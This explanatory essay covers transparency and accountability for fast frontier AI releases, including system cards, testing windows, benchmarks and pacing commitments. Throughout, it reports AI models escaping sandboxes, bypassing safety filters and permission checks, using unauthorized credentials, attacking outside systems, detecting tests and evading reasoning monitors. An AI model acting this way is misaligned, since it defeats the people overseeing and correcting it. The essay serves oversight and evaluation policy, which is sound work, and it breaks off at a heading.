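# Transparency and accountability for fast-moving generative AI releases

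## What transparency and accountability mean for an AI release

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, code and other material on request. A few companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws often define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Some of these models can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems, and their developers know far more about them than anyone else.

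Transparency and accountability are two answers to that imbalance. Transparency means making information about a model, its testing or a company's conduct available to people outside the company. Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another, and the other can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Companies and governments often use one word where they mean the other, but either can exist without the other.

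### What outsiders can know at each stage

Release is the step that makes a model usable outside its developer. It can be a limited preview for chosen customers, a paid interface, a consumer product, or a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Much also happens before and after release, and the Mythos line of models, which the US company Anthropic released in 2026, went through the whole sequence.

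To train a model, a developer runs very large amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights until its output improves. Outsiders see almost none of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the data in essentially one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, though website owners could recognize Anthropic's crawler, the program that collected their pages. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists much more that a company could share at this stage, including the computing cluster's location, ownership, total computing power, and security measures, which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, and how many weeks or months they will have.

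Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins weeks or months before release. Anthropic saw early signs in training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff received an early version on February 24, 2026, and the public learned of this six weeks later, on April 7. The review missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic admits emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions that the public never used.

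A few outsiders knew about the model sooner because Anthropic gave it to external testers, including government organizations. The testers examined risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and Anthropic took their results into account in its risk assessment.

The limited preview began on April 7. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners, many of them maintainers of important software, and only for cybersecurity. The same day, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer issues with a model on its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anyone could read the card, but only the partners and testers could check its claims by running the model. A day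 later Anthropic posted corrections. One removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader without access to the model could hardly have caught that mistake.

On June 9, Anthropic released a successor to the Preview for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Until then, access had been limited to organizations like the US government, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Independent researchers could now pay to test a model of this class, but Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in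 under 5% of sessions on average, but a researcher testing the new model's hacking skills could easily end up measuring the old one.

Updates then change what people are using, so the documents a customer read in June may not describe the model they use in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes a new large language model, although the numbering suggests a small revision. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from very low to low, and attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

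### Bovens's account of accountability

Someone outside Anthropic learned something at each of these stages, but whether anyone could make the company answer for it is a separate question. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed a narrow definition of accountability. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where critics complained of "accountability deficits" without agreeing on what the word meant. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

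The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The account must go to someone in particular who can ask questions about it. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like the loss of a career through bad publicity. They need not happen, because for Bovens the possibility of sanctions is enough to separate being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum does not have to impose the sanctions itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, and leave that to a parliament with power over the minister.

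Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because publishing information does not create a forum, though it may give an existing one what it needs to do its work. A company can put hundreds of pages online without having to answer to anyone. A developer can also be accountable without being transparent to the public. If a government agency examines a model in secret, questions the developer, and can forbid the release, the developer is fully accountable to the agency, but the public learns nothing and has to trust that the agency did its job well.

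Bovens's later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue, meaning that it intends to behave responsibly. The mechanism is easier to check, because one can look for a forum and see what powers it has.

For an AI release, the accountability mechanism raises four questions that anyone can ask about a system card, a law or an audit: who learns what, when they learn it, who can check it, and what consequences follow. All but the question of timing come directly from the definition. Bovens treated accountability as happening after the fact, though he noted that officials who expect a bad judgment often adjust their conduct beforehand. Timing needs more emphasis for AI models because a release may be irreversible, since a company cannot recall weights that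 others have already downloaded.

Readers of the Mythos Preview card, for example, learned a great deal on the day the preview began but could check little of it. A partner could stop using the model, and a government with a disclosure law could investigate a false statement, but most readers had no such power.

Bovens also asked why an actor feels compelled to give an account. The reason may be a superior's authority, a contract, or the actor's own choice. This matters in AI because companies took on most of the early obligations voluntarily and could drop them the same way. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, for example, was voluntary. The company has a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but Anthropic said the framework did not require the restriction.

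### Evaluation, audit and disclosure

Testing, checking and reporting a model are separate activities. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a political influence campaign as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, saying that the test appeared to have become too easy to measure differences between models and that the campaign's targets were simulated people.

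Those reasons are sensible, but they are the developer's own reasons for setting aside an unwelcome score, and most of the evaluations of this model were done in-house. METR, an independent research organization, separately tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But METR's tests don't show whether Anthropic interpreted its other results fairly.

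That would be a job for an audit, in which an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's systems, practices or claims against a standard or against what the company has said. National audit offices do this when they check an agency's accounts to see whether it spent money properly. An auditor of the influence test would ask for the transcripts, the scoring rules and the threshold that Anthropic wrote before the test, and then say whether "inconclusive" was a fair description. Some assessors, usually called embedded evaluators, go further and work inside a company with part of an employee's access.

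Disclosure means telling people what happened. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic reported the incident in the system card and rated it low severity. Readers learned about the incident and its rating but had no means to confirm either. Disclosure can also be partial. A company under assessment may ask for redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, and readers then have to judge the report without knowing what is missing.

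### Where the instruments came from

Today's practice is based on documents and promises from 2018 to 2024. Companies have since changed their practices, and California and the European Union have passed laws covering part of the subject.

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, written for a January 2019 conference, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each trained model. Most of the group worked at Google. They had in mind narrow systems that classify faces or comments, and worried mainly that these systems fail some groups of people more than others. The card's nine sections included the model's intended uses, the test data, and results broken down by group. In one example, when a program labeled people in photographs as smiling, it was wrong much more often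 for older men than for other people. In another, an early version of a filter for toxic comments did badly on text containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. They used this change to argue for a new card with every new version.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a developer might be unable to describe its training data and that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended third-party audits as a complement.

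OpenAI experimented with the timing of release instead. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full-size version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Size here means the number of parameters, or weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did over the next nine months.

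| Month in 2019 | Size of the GPT-2 model released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between the stages of the release, OpenAI watched online forums for misuse and gave four research institutions access to GPT-2, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse on the public forums that it could see, and conceded that it would probably not see activity by a state intelligence service. Meanwhile, students at two universities independently reproduced the model, and one group published its copy. Delaying the full release therefore allowed some time for study, but OpenAI alone could not decide how much.

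*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a staged release similar to OpenAI's in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, first offering access through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) identifies a gap in accountability in OpenAI's scheme, because the developer chose its own examiners, and an examiner who published something unflattering might lose access to the next model. The paper proposes that auditors work during the staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

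Governments first became involved through voluntary commitments, and in July 2023 the White House announced a set from seven US companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that 15 companies had signed by the end of 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text, which contains eight commitments. The signatories agreed to conduct internal and external red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults) and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations and effects on society.

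The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any others already released at the time. The duty to report began with a public release, so a company owed the public no report on a model that only its staff were using. The signatories could also leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible. The Associated Press observed that day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

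At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents, including China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to a longer list of commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which is earlier in a model's development than the White House promises covered. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had signed by February 2025. Researchers have since tried to measure how well the signatories kept their commitments.

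The signatories at Seoul explicitly promised both transparency and accountability. They would publish how they carried out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and would share more detailed material with trusted parties such as their home governments. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. They treated accountability more narrowly, as internal governance in which each company would assign roles and resources and keep its own procedures under review. This can still be accountability in Bovens's sense, because a board or a chief executive can be a forum, but the companies gave no outside body the power to decide whether one of them had crossed its own threshold.

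## How the pace of releases strains oversight

The companies that made voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 promised to test their models before release, but not for any particular length of time. In the first week of September 2026, four of them released new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Google released a general model and a cybersecurity version of it the next day, announcing them on its blog in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 the same week (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, 2026).

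More releases came in the weeks before and after. Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash in late July and 3.7 Flash about three weeks before 3.8. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*, Oberoi (2026) counts three Flash models in six weeks. The change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) shows that OpenAI added an appendix for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and another for a line of always-on agents a week later.

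### Shorter testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing a new model from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of that model's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

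A one-week test of GPT-4 would have ended about seven weeks before testers found those capabilities. The comparison is a little unfair, because testers in 2023 were still inventing their methods, and a week with ready-made tests probably covers more now. But TechBriefly also lists complaints that OpenAI had tested less advanced versions than the ones it released, or had cited an earlier model's results without testing the new one, and better tools don't fix either problem. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

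Fifteen months later, in July 2026, testers across the industry described much the same thing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them had days with a model where they used to have weeks. They often shared a single API endpoint (a connection for sending queries to a model) with other testers, and it limited how much anyone could send. A tester who uses up the day's quota by noon effectively has only half the scheduled testing time.

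Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems all arise because companies give outsiders access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". A company may not invite back a tester who insists on three more weeks.

Both reports depend on what testers told journalists, often anonymously, and testers have reason to want more time to test. OpenAI's own staff, though, had little to gain by criticizing their employer.

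### More models than testers

Even generous windows don't help if there are too few people to use them. A simple measure, the testing load, shows when that happens:

Testing load = releases per week × weeks per test ÷ number of teams

The number of releases each week, multiplied by the number of weeks one team needs to review a release, gives the number of teams needed to keep up. If there are fewer teams than that, the backlog grows.

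Suppose that developers release one model a week, that a proper test takes one team 12 weeks, and that there are eight teams. These numbers are invented for illustration. Every 12 weeks, developers release 12 models, 1.5 times the eight that the teams can test, so the backlog grows by four models, or about 17 a year.

| Change | Releases per week | Weeks per test | Teams | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
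| None | 1 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Shorter tests | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| More teams | 1 | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Fewer releases | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 0.75 |

Halving test length to six weeks, doubling the number of testing teams, or halving the number of releases would each halve the workload per team, but the drawbacks are very different. A six-week test would have missed the GPT-4 capabilities that took two months to find. Doubling the number of teams costs money, and someone has to train the new testers. Halving the number of releases reduces developers' revenue and makes customers wait, and one company can't do it alone.

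Models can also end up waiting when the average load is below 1, because releases come in bunches. With 16 teams and a load of 0.75, 12 teams are busy on average and four are free. A week like the first week of September, when four companies released models, would occupy all four free teams for three months. Another such week soon afterwards would leave models waiting for a team.

If outside testers haven't finished by release day, a developer that invited them voluntarily can release the model anyway. A testing backlog therefore leads to shorter tests or to models that no outsider tested at all. People described shorter tests to the Financial Times and Axios.

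People who only read the results have a backlog too, even when developers publish on time. Campsie and colleagues counted roughly 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking the claims would take much longer, partly because developers run the same benchmark with different tools and settings.

### Benchmarks that cost more and show less

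A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Once the best models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows which of them is more capable, or by how much. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on a very hard set of mathematics problems, 99.9% on a test of coping with unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

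ExploitBench shows how misleading a saturated test can be. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on it, so Astra looked about a quarter better. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older security flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. An outside tester who had only the old benchmark would have badly underestimated the improvement.

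But harder tests are expensive. EquiStamp, which evaluates models for others, received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including computing power. Testers would also need to replace each flaw once the software's maker patched it.

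One frontier company dismissed this and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it would turn the test into a search for flaws that could be used in real attacks. Something similar has already happened by accident during OpenAI's evaluation with recent flaws, when Astra discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

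If a developer also replaces its benchmarks with each generation, readers can no longer follow a capability from one model to the next, as Campsie and colleagues observe. With several generations a year, a new benchmark may not stay in use long enough for a trend to appear.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators must then guess how it would act outside the test. Chan told Axios that models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated, and also cheat more. According to Campsie and colleagues, Anthropic has reported this awareness in its own models and acknowledged that it lowers confidence in the results.

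More testing time helps with this problem, but only up to a point. Testers can build a more realistic setting, with plausible files, colleagues and deadlines, but this is slow work, and the next model may still recognize it as a test. Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts for signs that it suspects a test. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

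A short testing window makes these problems worse because a tester with three days will use existing tests, which are the ones a new model is most likely to recognize.

### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, thinks the danger no longer begins at release, as the discussion so far has assumed. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. A capable model that acts against its developer's intentions could do damage during training or internal testing. Axios published the remark a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test.

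On this view, testing required before release can come too late, however long it lasts. Outside testing would have to begin during training, and certainly before staff start to use the model widely. Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use of Mythos Preview was a small step in this direction, although it missed the most concerning behavior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legally requiring companies to assess a model's risks each time they begin training it or using it internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

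Tests of a model halfway through training can supplement tests of the finished model but can't replace them, because the developer may change the model a great deal before release. Someone therefore has to test it again later, which adds to the testing load. In 2025, people at OpenAI complained that the company had tested an early version of a model and released a later one.

Testing can also be dangerous in itself, as the Hugging Face case showed. Chan favors earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring, but doesn't think they solve the underlying problem: it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

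### Law that moves in years

Legislators struggled to keep up with new technology long before generative AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use a related term, the "pacing problem", for what happens when a technology develops faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond.

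Faster legislatures would close the pacing gap, but they would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers who act early have to guess at the harm.

Companies release generative AI models faster than governments make rules for them. Seven companies made promises about AI at the White House in July 2023, but California didn't pass SB 53, its law on frontier AI transparency, until more than two years later. Google released three Flash models in six weeks. In April 2025, City AM noted, neither the UK nor the US had binding rules on testing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI firms.

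A law that names a particular benchmark or danger may be obsolete before it takes effect, but a duty to publish test results applies to whatever the company tests next. Legislators can also let an agency adjust the numbers in a law. Amodei has proposed a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The agency would still need staff who can keep up with new releases.

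### Reasons the pace may matter less

The number of releases can exaggerate the work of oversight, because many releases are small changes or variants of one model. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that the two, like the pair before them, are one model with different safeguards. Testers need to measure what that model can do without safeguards only once, though each set of safeguards needs its own check.

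A version number doesn't show how large a change is. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 improved on its June predecessor in coding and multi-step office work. Scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra suggest the change was uneven. The newer model's score barely rose on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 92.6% to 93.7%, but went from 21.4% to 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific work with a computer. Anthropic also raised its rating of the model's risk. A sensible compromise would be to run a short test on every update and a long one when the short test finds a big difference, though someone would still have to test every update.

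Another reply is that ordinary use reveals faults that no test would find. A few dozen testers can't imagine everything that millions of users will try, so a model held back for another six months would still surprise its developer on the first day of release. Mythos Preview's worst behavior, for example, was discovered only in use. Incidents also lead to better tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

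This is a good argument for staged release and close monitoring, but a weaker one for speed. Learning from use takes time, and it works when the harm is small, somebody notices it, and the developer can still fix or withdraw the model. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", which left the first group very little time to find problems. On September 22, 19 days after the release, the company corrected some of Astra's published health scores because it had discovered that it set up the tests incorrectly.

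AI may also speed up testing, which would reduce the weeks per test in the load formula. OpenAI probed Astra's safeguards with automated attackers, which can try thousands of attacks in the time a person tries a few. This mainly helps developers, because an outsider with a shared, limited connection will only reach the limit sooner.

AI speeds up development as well as testing. If it halves the time each test takes but doubles the number of releases, the total testing time stays the same. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Automated testing would have to improve at least that quickly to keep up, and nobody has shown that it has.

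### Slowing down instead

Developers could slow down if testing can't be done faster. The idea dates back at least to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and it has lately gained support inside the companies. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and other senior Anthropic staff joined people from OpenAI in signing a letter that asked for the means to pace AI development, and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic had also made some temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

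In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from studying them. Current models can do both. Amodei believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

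Anthropic's most concrete step came on November 30, with a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Amodei's essay in which he says that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reports that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, but it did so after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model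 training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a first small step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Lifland reports estimates of how much these measures would slow AI progress, based on the AI Futures Project's computer model. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because it holds up one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, the wait would have a larger effect, delaying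 the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer delay, about four months, is well short of Amodei's year or two.

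These figures are rough, since they all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses their high uncertainty. The AI Futures Project is also an advocate, having called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. It still called the 14-day wait non-negligible and useful as practice. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he likens the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

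Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are great. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a delay of weeks would matter mostly as a precedent.

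The benefits for outside testers are even less certain. Delaying one company's next model by six weeks gives testers six more weeks with the current models, but it barely changes the average testing load across the industry. The 14-day wait restricts one use of a new model, and its terms don't give anyone outside the company access to it. Testers who did have access would get two weeks with a model before the company could use it to help build its successor.

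Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle if so. Amodei's answer in the September essay was to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify its pacing commitments.

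## System cards: what they report and what they leave out

Most of what the public knows about a new AI model comes from its system card. Two long ones appeared in the first week of September 2026: Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each company wrote its own card, including the summaries of outside testers' findings, and ran most of the tests itself.

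### Two cards, part by part

The training summary is one of the shortest parts of either card. OpenAI explains in two paragraphs that it filtered a diverse set of data, partly to remove personal information, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach Astra to reason before it answers. Anthropic takes about a page and adds the model's knowledge cutoff (June 2026) and its standards for the crowd workers who rate and test its models. Neither summary gives the model's size, the amount of computing power or the name of any dataset. A publisher couldn't tell from either one whether its books were in the training data.

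Anthropic then devotes 40 pages to its model's capabilities, from software engineering to organic chemistry. OpenAI put most of its capability scores in its launch announcement and kept the card mainly for safety. For rival companies' models, Anthropic generally uses figures from the rivals themselves or from public leaderboards, so two numbers side by side in one of its charts may come from different test conditions.

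Companies test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's High level means that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and its Critical level means that it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. Anthropic calls its versions CB-1 and CB-2. Both companies treated their September models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

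OpenAI and Anthropic used different methods. OpenAI set a numerical threshold for each test, usually the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra met three of the four thresholds for High. For Critical, OpenAI introduced three new tests and set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it acknowledged was difficult. Astra met none of them. Anthropic relied more on expert opinion. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model's advice would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third scored it 0.

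Neither company gives a clear rule for turning such results into a verdict. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", and Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1. Both companies chose the more cautious answer here, but a reader couldn't have predicted that from the scores alone.

The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI has retired one in which a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model was not told that only one would, but some versions inferred this from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". Readers know this only because OpenAI reviewed the transcripts and chose to report what it found.

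Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI then had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step of every task with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

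OpenAI says it judged misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is harder to monitor in Astra than in Sol. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. But there probably was a real improvement, because in tests of the models' actions, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction 64% of the time when it met one, compared with 19% for Astra.

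Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off. The card also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment.

Companies hold back more about their safeguards because attackers could use the details. OpenAI describes this part of its card as a public summary of a more detailed internal report. The summary reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, but also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, twice as many as before. OpenAI discloses that its monitor for misaligned behavior doesn't cover one of its developer interfaces. It also says that four private organizations tried to break the safeguards and found nothing that met its criteria for a serious failure,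 but it doesn't name them or say how long they had.

The results from named outside testers are among the most candid parts of the card. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. The model's output included suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. The institute didn't complete all the tests it wanted to run.

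Outsiders can also miss what a company finds. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and a lot of time, and it broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours and the official release of a widely used browser after 41 hours. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it might have underestimated how dangerous Astra is.

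The card gives little detail about the release decision itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on the unpublished safeguards report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The card doesn't report whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI also writes that it will not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", but doesn't specify the limit. Anthropic refers readers to a separate risk report, published in August with redactions, for its full reasoning. That report covers the company's models as of July 15, so Anthropic's card has to explain what the newer model changes.

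### Judging a single claim

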